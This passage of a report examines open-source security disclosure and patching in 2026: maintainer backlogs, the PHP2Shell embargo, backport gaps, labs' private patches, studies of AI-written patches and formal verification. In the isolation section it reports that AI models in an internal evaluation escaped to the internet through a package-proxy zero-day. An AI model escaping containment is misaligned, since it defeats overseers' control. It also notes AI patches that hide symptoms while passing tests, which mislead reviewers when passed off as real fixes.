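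After 19 weeks, the backlog is 76 reports and a new report waits 89 days. A week later the wait is 93 days, so new reports will miss a 90-day deadline. An outsider wouldn't notice until about week 32, when the first of these reports passes its deadline, because until then the project would have met every deadline. With a 45-day deadline, new reports would start to miss it after about ten weeks, and with a 30-day deadline, after less than seven.

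Suppose the maintainers have 60 hours a week between them and each valid report takes ten hours: four to assess it, four to write and test the fix, and two for the advisory and release. If finders send tested fixes, the maintainers might need only one hour to review each fix instead of four to write and test it.

| What the finders provide | Hours per report | Fixes per week | When new reports start to miss a 90-day deadline |
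|---|---|---|---|
| A report only | 10 | 6 | After 19 weeks |
| A tested fix, which saves three hours | 7 | 8.6 | After 77 weeks |
| A tested fix and a clear explanation, which save four hours | 6 | 10 | Never |
| A tested fix, in a project where this saves only one hour | 9 | 6.7 | After 26 weeks |

The last row is probably closest to curl, where the fix is usually quick and the assessment takes longest. For such a project, a short explanation and a good reproducer may be worth more than a patch. Stenberg asks reporters for all three, and wants the first paragraph to be written by a person who understands the problem. Patches also save less time if they need rewriting. Some patches from the OSS Scanner were almost exactly right, but more often a developer had to work out the fix from the report.

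The backlog would also shrink if the old flaws ran out. Suppose the project has 240 old flaws, and eight of the ten weekly reports concern these while the other two concern mistakes in recent code. The old flaws run out after 30 weeks, when the backlog is 120 reports and the wait is 140 days. From then on, the project fixes four more flaws a week than it receives, so it clears the backlog by week 60. Only reports that arrive between about week 19 and week 41 miss the 90-day deadline.

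It is unclear whether any large project is close to that point. In May, after AI tools had led to more than 200 corrections in curl, Stenberg noticed that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find, but the project confirmed dozens more security flaws by November. Better models can find flaws that earlier ones missed, and developers keep adding new mistakes. AI can help with those too, if a project has the staff to act on what it finds. OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. They found three of these within days of their introduction, and Google fixed them in that time too.

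Maintainers give some priority to serious flaws rather than working strictly in order of arrival. Anthropic's May figures imply that maintainers had patched 14% of the high- and critical-severity flaws it reported, but only 2% of the others. curl also moved up a release to fix its one serious flaw while less urgent work waited. A lab that depends on an overloaded project may therefore still get a dangerous flaw fixed quickly, if a maintainer has had time to read the report and recognize the danger.

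## The PHP emergency of October 2026 and the limits of secrecy

PHP's developers saw the first signs of a flaw in 2024 but did not realize how serious it was. They released a fix on 21 October 2026, ten weeks after researchers using AI showed them that attackers could use it to take over web servers. During those weeks the researchers, the developers and several large companies tried to keep the flaw secret, and almost succeeded.

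No published account names an AI lab as a victim. OpenAI was involved because its model helped to find the flaw, and it had to wait for PHP's developers to release the fix. The emergency tested open-source disclosure on a large scale, since PHP runs roughly 70% of the websites whose server language outsiders can identify, according to Scribner's *Black October* (2026).

### What the flaws allowed

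PHP2Shell is the name for two related flaws, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. Under the right conditions, either one let an attacker without an account run code on a server. PHP's developers rated both 9.2 out of 10. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays for work on the language, explains how they worked in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

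PHP limits how much memory each request may use, so that one visitor can't exhaust the server's memory. When a request reaches the limit, PHP stops it with an error. In the first flaw, a request that hit the limit at a particular moment left internal data half-finished, and PHP later treated that data as complete. The second flaw affected workers, the processes that handle one request after another. A fatal error could leave a worker pointing to memory from an earlier request, and a later request would then use that memory after PHP had released it.

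On servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server, the first attack worked with default settings and before any of the site's own code ran, so a careful website developer could not have prevented it. On PHP-FPM, another common way to run PHP, the attacker had to go through the website's application.

*Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the flaws affected PHP 5.4 and all later versions. Version 5.4 came out in March 2012, more than 5,200 days before the reports of August 2026. That is nearly twice the average lifetime of 2,872 days that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for PHP flaws.

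### Why nobody fixed it in 2024

Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found worrying bugs in 2024 that nobody could exploit, so nobody fixed them. Calif, the security company that later built the attack, gives a slightly different account in *php2shell*: "exploitation was not proven, hence the bug was not fixed".

Calif begins its history in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found an earlier flaw in the way PHP handled its memory limit. He thought his attack was too dangerous to publish. In 2020 someone reported that very long variables could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind, which seemed harmless. Calif credits a 2024 audit by the security company Quarkslab with rediscovering the problem.

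The PHP Foundation gives a slightly different account of the discovery and an explanation for the delay that is less flattering to PHP. One of its contractors found the first signs while fixing another problem from the audit. The developers suspected that an attack might be possible, but they had no concrete method and gave priority to other flaws with an obvious impact.

The developers also had several possible fixes and couldn't agree on one. Some would have broken existing programs or given attackers a new way to stop a server from responding. Others required changes to many extensions that outsiders maintain. The security team made decisions by consensus and feared shipping the wrong fix, so work stalled and restarted over months. The foundation calls this a "structural failure" and blames both how the team made decisions and its lack of resources. This account is probably more reliable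 than the short version because it embarrasses the people who gave it. The missing proof made the delay easier to accept, but the developers had already tried to fix the flaw without it.

The public could learn little about the audit's open findings. A message on a security mailing list covers 17 security issues, one of which (CVE-2024-8928) was still unpublished in April 2025 (Openwall, 2025). It may have been unrelated to PHP2Shell. Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues (2025) withheld details of security issues from the audit report until PHP had applied the fixes.

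### Ten weeks under embargo

In 2026 OpenAI invited Calif to join Patch the Planet, and Calif began auditing PHP. Calif did not expect to find anything critical, because other teams had already searched PHP extensively with AI. The PHP Foundation had helped scan the code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier that year.

But Calif's researchers knew Esser's work and asked questions based on it. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found a first route into the popular publishing system WordPress within days, and later found two more reliable attacks. Krebs quotes Wiz, which also found the flaws, as saying the attack was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" before AI models lowered the barrier. Calif's account suggests that knowing where to look also helped.

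| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack; OpenAI separately reports the same cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 17 October | Amazon's sensors record the first attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, later | PHP's developers warn users to prepare for an urgent update |
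| 21 October, 03:02 UTC | Cloudflare starts to filter out attacks |
| 21 October, 13:40 UTC | PHP's developers release the fix |
| 23 October | They warn of a third flaw, without a fix |
| 19 November | They fix seven more critical flaws |

From 11 August, the fix was the top priority for everyone at the foundation who worked on security. OpenAI says it led the wider coalition, while PHP's maintainers led the work on the fix and its release. Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections. Whittaker says the plan was to get the fix to the companies with the most server space before its public release.

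The process took 71 days from the first report, within the traditional 90-day deadline. Anthropic's planned 30-day deadline for critical flaws, if applied strictly, would have made the details public on 10 September, almost six weeks before there was a fix.

The foundation had been aiming for a 22 October release. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that the project moved the release forward after the CVE numbers leaked. Daniel Scherzer, one of the developers, pushed the changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

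For almost 23 hours after the leak, the public knew that something was wrong with PHP but had no fix to install. Cybersecurity agencies in Europe, Japan and Australia issued warnings. The US National Security Agency did too (Jacobson, 2026, *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw*). Several governments took websites offline before the fix came out, and Nintendo and other companies shut down services while they dealt with the flaws. Scribner reports that dozens of sites went offline, while Greig (2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*) reports hundreds. Most were down only briefly.

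### Attacks before and after the fix

Amazon later reported an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*). The CVE numbers leaked three days after the attempt, so the leak can't explain it. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. Theft would mean that the embargo had failed without anyone noticing, while independent discovery would mean that it could not have worked completely, however discreet its members were.

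OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Amazon's report doesn't contradict this, because Calif and OpenAI had reported the flaws in August. But defenders rarely notice quiet attacks they aren't looking for, so earlier use of the flaws is hard to rule out.

Once the fix was public, the number of attempts rose quickly. The headline of Riley's *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (2026) puts attempts in the millions by 22 October. The security company CrowdSec counted attackers' addresses instead. Its *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that 1,187 addresses had sent attacks to CrowdSec users' servers by the end of the fifth day, with new ones appearing at a steady rate of about 130 a day from Friday to Sunday. The two counts are compatible, since a single address can send thousands of requests.

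Attempted attacks also do not show that anyone broke in. CrowdSec found that no public attack program worked reliably against a default PHP installation. Sanabria, a security commentator, reached a similar conclusion in the second week and had seen no evidence of a breach. Calif and Trail of Bits apparently had working attacks but had not released them.

On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network linked to the US government. Two days later, Whittaker still judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Both can be right, because a capable group may break into a few chosen targets while most criminals can't get their tools to work. Frontier labs are attractive targets for such groups, so the low number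 of ordinary attacks is only mildly reassuring for them. A lab with a seven-day release cooldown and no exemption for urgent fixes would have remained vulnerable until the day of Corvin's report.

### The third flaw and the November release

On 23 October PHP's developers announced another flaw, which the new releases did not fix. They recommended turning off a feature called session upload progress, which tracks how much of a file has arrived, and waiting for the next routine release. The Hacker News (2026) noted that only websites with a particular combination of settings were at risk.

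Users had to rely on this workaround for almost four weeks. Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that on the morning of 19 November the project was preparing a release that it expected to fix the flaw, by then numbered CVE-2026-115560. The updates came out the same day and fixed seven critical flaws. According to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026), one of the seven was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

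As with Log4Shell, operators who installed the emergency fix immediately had to update again a few weeks later. The first fix was incomplete despite ten weeks of private testing. Public attention probably helped expose the remaining problems, though it also gave attackers more to study.

### Users without a fix or a warning

PHP's developers released fixes for versions 8.2 to 8.5, but they no longer maintain version 8.1 or anything older. Greig quotes Joviane Jardim of the security company Detectify, who estimated that roughly half of all PHP websites run those older versions. If that is right and PHP runs 70% of websites, about a third of all websites had no official fix. Both figures are rough, but the number of websites without a fix was clearly very large.

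A fix existed for some of these users. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) mentions source-code backports for PHP 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1. An operator could compile PHP with one of them or get a repaired package from a supplier. A lab's engineers could do this in a day, but the owner of a small shop's website probably doesn't know which version of PHP it uses. Jardim warned that nobody may be watching the oldest sites.

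Like OpenSSL, PHP is built into devices such as routers, network drives and company appliances. Sanabria considered these a low risk as long as strangers couldn't reach them, and advised patching public websites first. An AI lab is more likely to have PHP in such a device or on an old marketing site than in the software that serves its models.

Small operators also had no part in the embargo. A large web host's customers might have been safe before they heard of PHP2Shell, but people who ran their own servers learned of it from the 20 October warning. Under the original plan, these small operators would at least have received the news and the fix together.

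Telling more people in advance would have increased the risk of a leak. Suppose that each organization in on the secret has a 1% chance of letting it out, independently of the others. With 50 organizations, the chance of at least one leak is

*1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%*

If each of 500 organizations had an independent 1% chance of leaking a flaw, the chance of at least one leak would be more than 99%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why an embargo has to favour a few large companies. OpenAI has used the PHP case to draw up a five-stage disclosure plan in which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). This gives the choice to people who know their users, but it also gives them another difficult task.

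### How many servers are patched

Censys, a company that scans the internet, publishes hourly data on affected and repaired servers in its *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. The tracker classifies each server by the PHP version it reports. A server that hides its version is therefore hard to classify, and one with a backported fix may still report an old version number and look vulnerable.

On 22 October, Arghire (2026) noted in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers were running outdated versions. At the end of the month, Whittaker wrote that much of the internet was still vulnerable and that he expected patching to continue for some time, but he gave no percentage. Since 19 November, a server with only the October fix is no longer fully up to date, so any percentage would also need a date and a definition of "patched".

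### The people behind PHP

The PHP security team dealt with the emergency. A week earlier, one of its members had described the team as "a small group of volunteers and PHP Foundation contractors" with limited time (Daubois, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, 2026). The foundation pays some of the team's members, but the team makes its decisions separately.

The foundation had been adding people throughout the year. In May 2026 it used a grant from Alpha-Omega, which funds open-source security, to set up a second team to help with security across PHP and its related projects. Alexandre Daubois joined the foundation in July to work on security reports. Scherzer joined temporarily in September to fix weaknesses that did not meet PHP's definition of a security flaw. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) explains that AI tools had found a large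 number of these weaknesses.

Between 1 July and mid-October the security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In a Reuters story that Whittaker links to, the foundation's director described it as underfunded, with one full-time staff member. Most of the others are contractors or volunteers. The foundation says its funding let several people work on the PHP2Shell flaw full-time, eventually around the clock.

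Getting the finished fix to many users also depended on unpaid work. PHP publishes source code, but many users install ready-made packages. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared such packages after the release date moved, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

### Can an embargo survive AI?

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which makes traditional embargoes less effective. He wants projects to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

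Open-source projects reveal many such clues. When a maintainer merges a fix, anyone can see both the old code and the new code. An agent can compare them, work out which input the new code rejects, build that input and try it on a copy of the old version. Skilled people have always been able to do this, but only slowly and for a few projects. A partial warning also helps attackers, because they learn which project to watch.

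The cost to users depends on two intervals. Let *g* be the time from the first public clue until a user installs the fix, and *r* the time an attacker needs to turn the clue into a working attack. The user is then exposed for

*max(0, g − r)*

Suppose a project releases a fix four days after merging it, the median that Imtiaz and colleagues found, and a user installs it a week later, so *g* is 11 days. The user is exposed for one day if the attacker needs ten days to exploit the flaw, but for almost all 11 if an agent can do it in an hour. Madhavapeddy's remedy reduces *g*, which defenders can control, unlike the time an attacker needs.

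Some of the evidence from PHP fits his argument. OffSeq's decoy servers received the first requests that seemed designed to exhaust PHP's memory at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, seven hours after the CVE numbers leaked and 16 hours before the fix. Either more than the numbers had leaked or somebody had guessed well. A second kind of request, aimed at session upload progress, began arriving less than three hours after the release. The decoys could not show whether any of these attacks would have worked.

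Greig reported that most attackers could now use AI to build a working attack in under an hour. After five days, CrowdSec still knew of no reliable public attack tool for PHP2Shell, so Greig's estimate was too pessimistic in this case, at least for public tools. But attackers don't have to publish their tools, and Corvin's report suggests that at least one group had a working attack within a week.

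Whittaker disagrees with Madhavapeddy and counts the PHP case as a success for coordinated disclosure. The embargo largely held, the biggest hosts had time to prepare, and the mass attacks he had expected did not come. He also thinks everyone was lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit.

His argument is fair, but the PHP case did not really test Madhavapeddy's. PHP's developers apparently kept the fix out of the public code until the morning of the release, so for ten weeks an agent had nothing to compare. The embargo depended on people keeping quiet, and they mostly did. Log4j's developers, by contrast, discussed and merged their fix in public days before releasing it. Many projects work this way, and doing so is now much riskier. They could prepare fixes privately, as PHP did, but this takes extra work and excludes the outside volunteers who might have tested them.

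### Fixed in public, vulnerable in release

Some projects leave the clue in public for much longer. Developers usually make changes on a project's *main branch*, the current working copy of its code, and maintain released versions separately. A fix on the main branch reaches users of a released version only if somebody copies it to that version. Roi Nisimi of the security company Orca calls a missing copy a *backport gap*. In Bressers' interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (2026), Nisimi describes cases where even the latest release lacked the fix.

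Such a gap is worse than an ordinary delay because nobody may be working to close it. The maintainers think they have fixed the flaw, and users of the newest release think they are safe. PHP 8.1 is different because PHP's developers openly state that they no longer update it.

Nisimi looked for security fixes that were on projects' main branches but missing from their releases. His most serious findings were easy to spot because developers had often put the number of a GitHub security advisory in the description of the fix, so he, or an attacker running the same search, could tell that the change was important and what it was for.

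He found that maintainers generally knew they were fixing a security flaw. They failed to copy the fix to other supported versions because copying is mostly manual work, and only they know which versions they still support. Small teams also tend to concentrate on new features. Some projects had a label to trigger the copying automatically, but maintainers never used it or the automation didn't work properly.

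Nisimi scans projects continuously and puts his results "in the thousands". The count is loose, and a release that lacks a fix isn't always vulnerable, because it may never have contained the faulty code. Orca also sells security products. Still, many of the affected projects were popular, and he considered the flaws serious. Even if only one result in ten were a real danger, attackers would have hundreds of flaws to choose from, each with its fix already published.

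## What labs can do while they wait for an upstream fix

A lab can apply a fix itself, or ask a coding model to write one, without waiting for maintainers to copy the fix into the release it runs. It can have the corrected version running the same day. Even without coding models, Google protected its servers from Heartbleed 17 days before the public could install an official fix. If private patches always worked, labs could fix almost any open-source flaw on their own schedule.

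Local patches work best when a lab knows about the flaw, has the source code, builds the program itself and runs it only on its own servers. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it patched redis-py in 2023. An inference server such as vLLM is another good candidate, because a lab that depends on it probably has engineers who know the code.

### Where a private patch fails

A patch protects only the copies that the lab rebuilds. Patching libwebp in the operating system doesn't fix the copy inside Pillow. To fix that copy, the lab has to compile Pillow with the patched libwebp instead of installing the prebuilt wheel, and do the same for every other package that contains libwebp. If a supplier delivers a program without its source code, the lab can't rebuild it.

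Labs also rely on other companies' services when they rent cloud machines, keep code on GitHub or send data to contractors. If a contractor's web server has a flaw in PHP, a lab can send over a finished patch and ask the contractor to install it, or it can stop sending data.

A lab can run a secret fix on its own servers fairly safely, since outsiders never see the code. But if the lab includes the fix in a program it gives to users, such as Claude Code, anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what changed. A lab that takes part in an embargo may also have promised not to release the fix before the agreed date. Its users then have to wait for the upstream fix, even though its own servers are already protected.

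Upstream maintainers may later reject the lab's patch or choose a different fix. PHP's developers could not agree for months on how to fix PHP2Shell, and a lab that had picked a fix early might have had to remove it and test the official version. A company that wrote its own password check for Ray in 2023 would have had to maintain that check through every release until 2.52.0.

A lab cannot privately patch malicious code that nobody has noticed. For example, a lab that built its own Debian package from Jia Tan's xz archive in March 2024 would have compiled the backdoor into it.

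### The upkeep of private patches

Each upstream release raises the question of the patch again. Somebody has to apply it to the new code, resolve any conflicts and check that it still closes the flaw. Suppose a lab carries 40 private patches to software that has 12 releases a year, and each merge takes two hours. The total is

*40 × 12 × 2 = 960 hours a year*

or nearly half of one engineer's working time. A frontier lab can afford that. The awkward part is that the work falls on the few people who know the code, often in the same week that a release fixes something urgent.

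A coding model can do much of the merging. The table assumes that a person then needs half an hour to review each merge. The last two rows assume that the lab writes its 40 patches at a steady pace over the year and drops each one after three releases, by which time upstream has accepted it.

| Arrangement | Merges a year | Hours of human work a year |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers merge all 40 patches into every release | 480 | 960 |
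| A model merges them and engineers review | 480 | 240 |
| The same, but one merge in ten needs two more hours | 480 | 336 |
| Engineers merge, and upstream accepts each patch after three months | 120 | 240 |
| A model merges, engineers review, and upstream accepts each patch after three months | 120 | 60 |

With these numbers, getting patches accepted upstream saves as much time as using the model does. Only upstream acceptance permanently ends the work on a patch, so a lab has a selfish reason to send its fixes to the maintainers. DeepSeek's fork of vLLM shows how far a private copy can drift from the original when its changes aren't merged upstream.

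The half-hour of review is hard to cut because a merge can disable a fix without anyone noticing. If that happens in one merge in a hundred, the lab loses about five protections a year while its records still list them as in place.

### The FLAWED study

How much review AI-written patches need depends on how often they are wrong. *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (August 2026, revised October) describes a large test by the password-manager company 1Password. The study is known as FLAWED, short for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects".

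The researchers chose six serious flaws in open-source software, each of which required changes in several places. The affected software included the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, and two AI tools, Spring AI (a library for building AI applications) and Gemini CLI (Google's coding assistant). Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, said in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that all six flaws were less than two months old. Models may have seen the fixes for older flaws in training, which would make them look better at patching than they are.

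OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to fix each flaw. The researchers used three working environments and nine sets of instructions, and ran every combination 20 times, for 540 attempts per model on each flaw and 6,480 in total. Some of the instructions deliberately gave wrong information about the cause or the right repair. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official patch.

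TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the breakdown of the failures, in the last three rows.

| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed what the program does | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

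1Password had expected a success rate above 67%. Even when the instructions contained only correct, carefully checked guidance, just 31% of the patches were clean, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong.

For a lab in a hurry, the first two rows combined (46%) may be the fairer measure, since a patch that rejects some valid input can be good enough for a week. But more than a third of these patches were fragile, because they blocked the known route to the dangerous code and left the code itself in place. In Spring AI, user text could reach a component that ran it as a command. Both models often filtered out certain characters instead of replacing the component with a restricted one, which was the proper repair. An attacker who found a way around the filter could still exploit the weakness.

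The 26% success rate for AI patches applies only to the study's test conditions. The researchers picked difficult flaws, kept the tools' default settings, limited costs and mixed in bad advice. After publication, critics told them that these constraints may have held the models back, which 1Password now acknowledges. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study left out stronger models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol.

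### Tests with better results

Other researchers have found much higher success rates, mostly on easier flaws or with narrower tests. The best model in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (July 2026) repaired 90% of its examples. Models did best on flaws with one standard remedy, such as weak password storage. The researchers counted a repair as successful if the insecure pattern was gone from the code and the secure one had appeared, a much easier standard than 1Password's.

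*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (October 2026) covers flaws that let users see or do things they shouldn't. Of the 2,735 AI-written patches that could be built, 1,925 (70%) also worked when the researchers ran them. That rate excludes patches that failed to build.

Applications built around language models seem harder to repair. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested AI agents on fixing flaws in these applications, and on average 72.3% of the patches passed the security tests or the functional tests but not both. An agent could easily stop the dangerous behaviour by breaking the feature, or keep the feature working but leave some of the danger.

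Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) shows how quickly the models have improved. The Georgia Tech team tested ten combinations of models and coding tools, in versions available in February 2026, on 63 crashes from a US government competition. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 (71%). A 2025 model had correctly repaired 33.

The team also read all 630 patches by hand and found errors that the automatic tests had missed. Even for the best combination, about a fifth of the patches that compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash were still wrong. Among all 145 such patches, the most common fault was changing what the program did. Others only hid the symptom, for instance by enlarging a block of memory instead of correcting the miscalculation that overran it.

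One of the flaws was a variant of Log4Shell, the Log4j vulnerability. Many agents restricted JNDI to certain protocols when they should have disabled the lookups. The first official fix for Log4Shell was similarly incomplete, so this kind of mistake isn't unique to AI.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) covers more recent models. On 5 November, a model called Wonder had the top score, 80.36%. The score combines finding flaws with patching them, so it is a weak measure of patching alone. To test patches, Vals AI compares the repaired program with the maintainers' own version on inputs the model hasn't seen, which is stricter than only checking whether the program still crashes.

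It also counts refusals as failures, and some models are trained to refuse work that looks like hacking. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.36% in its ordinary form and 74.58% through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security professionals models with fewer blocks. Refusals probably explain much of the difference. Anthropic expanded the program in October, but a volunteer who needs a patch urgently may not have applied.

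The newest models would probably do better than 26% on 1Password's six flaws, though nobody seems to have run them on the same test. Engineers can also help a model by showing it how the project fixed similar problems before. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) found that relevant past fixes improved the patches of all four models tested, while randomly chosen fixes made the patches of three models worse.

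### What remains for people to check

Generating patches is already cheap. An attempt in the FLAWED study cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including the automatic checks. If both models succeeded at the average rate, a clean fix cost about $8 to $11, and someone still had to pick it out from about three bad patches.

*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) estimates the cost of reviewing agents' patches. The security company Endor Labs gave AI agents programming tasks in code where real projects had once fixed a flaw, without telling the agents about the flaw. Claude Fable 5.1 produced 156 patches that passed the projects' ordinary tests, but only 67 of them (43%) also passed the hidden security tests. The run cost $672. Haynes estimates that reviewing all 156 patches would cost $7,800, assuming half an hour per patch and $100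 an hour for the engineer.

This test was more about writing secure code than repairing a known flaw, and Endor Labs sells security tools. But the same reasoning applies to private patches. A better model lowers the $672, but an engineer still has to review every patch because ordinary tests don't show which ones are safe.

Labs can automate some of the checking. Anthropic advised 1Password to test patches by running them as well as reading them, and to leave the final decision to human experts. Team Atlanta got better results by collecting patches from several agents and having another model choose between them, and three candidates were usually enough.

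Wrong patches also make engineers' existing fear of breaking something more reasonable. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports on a survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. The most common reason they gave for postponing a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). A model can save time, but if a fifth of its patches change a program's behaviour, engineers have good reason to hesitate before installing one on servers that millions of people use.

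### Turning the feature off or isolating it

A lab may not need a patch if it can do without the faulty feature. Mistral stopped its memory leak with one setting, and PHP's users could turn off session upload progress while they waited for the third fix. Disabling a feature is quick and easy to reverse, but it works only if the feature is optional and the setting blocks every route to the faulty code, which the first Log4j workarounds did not always do. PHP's memory limit, where PHP2Shell began, is hard to give up because it is a protection.

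Isolation means running the component where a successful attacker gains little. A lab could load users' images on a machine that holds no passwords, can't open outside connections and resets after each job. An attacker who exploits the flaw can still see the images on that machine and tamper with what it sends back, but would need a second flaw to get any further.

Software also enforces the boundary, so it may contain a second flaw. In July 2026, models in an internal evaluation escaped to the internet through a zero-day in a package proxy, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Artifactory, a JFrog product. OpenAI (2026) then accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it waited for the repair.

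The open-source tools that create such boundaries also have flaws. Anthropic lists a high-severity flaw that its models found in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines, and a medium-severity one in runc, which starts containers, a lighter form of isolation. The runc flaw could let a malicious container image write to files on the host machine. A lab that relies on isolation therefore has to patch these tools especially quickly.

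### Removing or rewriting the component

A lab that removes a dependency no longer has to wait for its maintainers. This is most attractive for a small package that does one simple job, as flatmap-stream did. Engineers can write the few functions they need or have a model write them. The lab is then responsible for any mistakes in the replacement, and outside researchers are unlikely to look for them. Endor Labs' results suggest that a model's first version may well contain mistakes.

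Removal also has to cover transitive dependencies. If vLLM needs a library, deleting it from the lab's own dependency list won't remove it. Teams in the OpenSSF survey reviewed transitive dependencies only about half the time, and 60% of organizations said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside packages they used, while 16% reported a decrease. Abby Kearns, who wrote the post, runs ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors, but the advice to drop unneeded packages is sound and takes little effort.

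Rewriting a component in a memory-safe language such as Rust prevents many of the errors that let a program read or write outside its allotted memory, including the one that caused Heartbleed. Google's Android team reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24%, mainly because developers wrote new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone.

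Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language does not fix mistakes in its logic or design. The flaws in Log4j and redis-py arose in Java and Python, which are already memory-safe, and Ray would still have lacked authentication if it had been translated into another language. The new version also has to copy years of odd behaviour that other programs rely on, and the lab then has to maintain it as a separate project. Rewriting a large library could take months, so it can reduce later emergencies but is little help during one.

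### Proving that a library cannot crash

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof can cover all of them. Formal verification used to be far too slow for most software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, a well-known success, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on 22 October with the company Theorem, describes proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The work built on OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, where each project already has small test programs that pass an arbitrary input to the library. The method has three steps:

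1. Take a test program and compile it together with the library.
2. Turn the test into a precise claim, that the compiled program will exit normally whatever input it receives.
3. Have Claude write a proof of the claim, which a separate program checks step by step.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that no input smaller than 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check in any of 239 test programs. The proofs apply to code for RISC-V, a type of processor, running in a mathematical model of Linux.

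The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read them, because the checking program accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files.

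This is a large advance, but it has limits for a lab that runs one of these libraries. Each proof covers only what one test program does with the library, and the lab's software may call other functions. Most servers also run different machine instructions, because they use other processors, mainly x86. Eight days later, Leip (2026) announced a proof that covers a complete 64-bit x86 program running on Linux, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. This removes a serious obstacle, since x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, but most of the libraries on a server remain unproven.

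A proof is also only as useful as the claim it proves. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating what the software should do and choosing realistic assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this service, but Log4Shell supports their argument. Log4j fetched an attacker's code without crashing, so a proof that it doesn't crash would not have ruled out the flaw. Such a proof could also hold for a backdoor that quietly ran its owner's commands.

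Labs can make stronger claims about code that has a precise published standard. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, matches its standard, but few libraries have one that precise.

When Claude had to repair a bug before it could finish a proof, the proof covers the repaired version, not the official release. Anyone who uses the official release has to wait for the maintainers to accept the fix or maintain it as a private patch.

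### Money and staff for maintainers

Labs and other large users have also tried to shorten the wait. In April, Anthropic announced up to $100 million in credits for using its models, $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation (Zemlin, 2026, *Introducing Project Glasswing*). Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, adds that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer who had been sceptical of AI-written patches, now considered some of them "pretty good".

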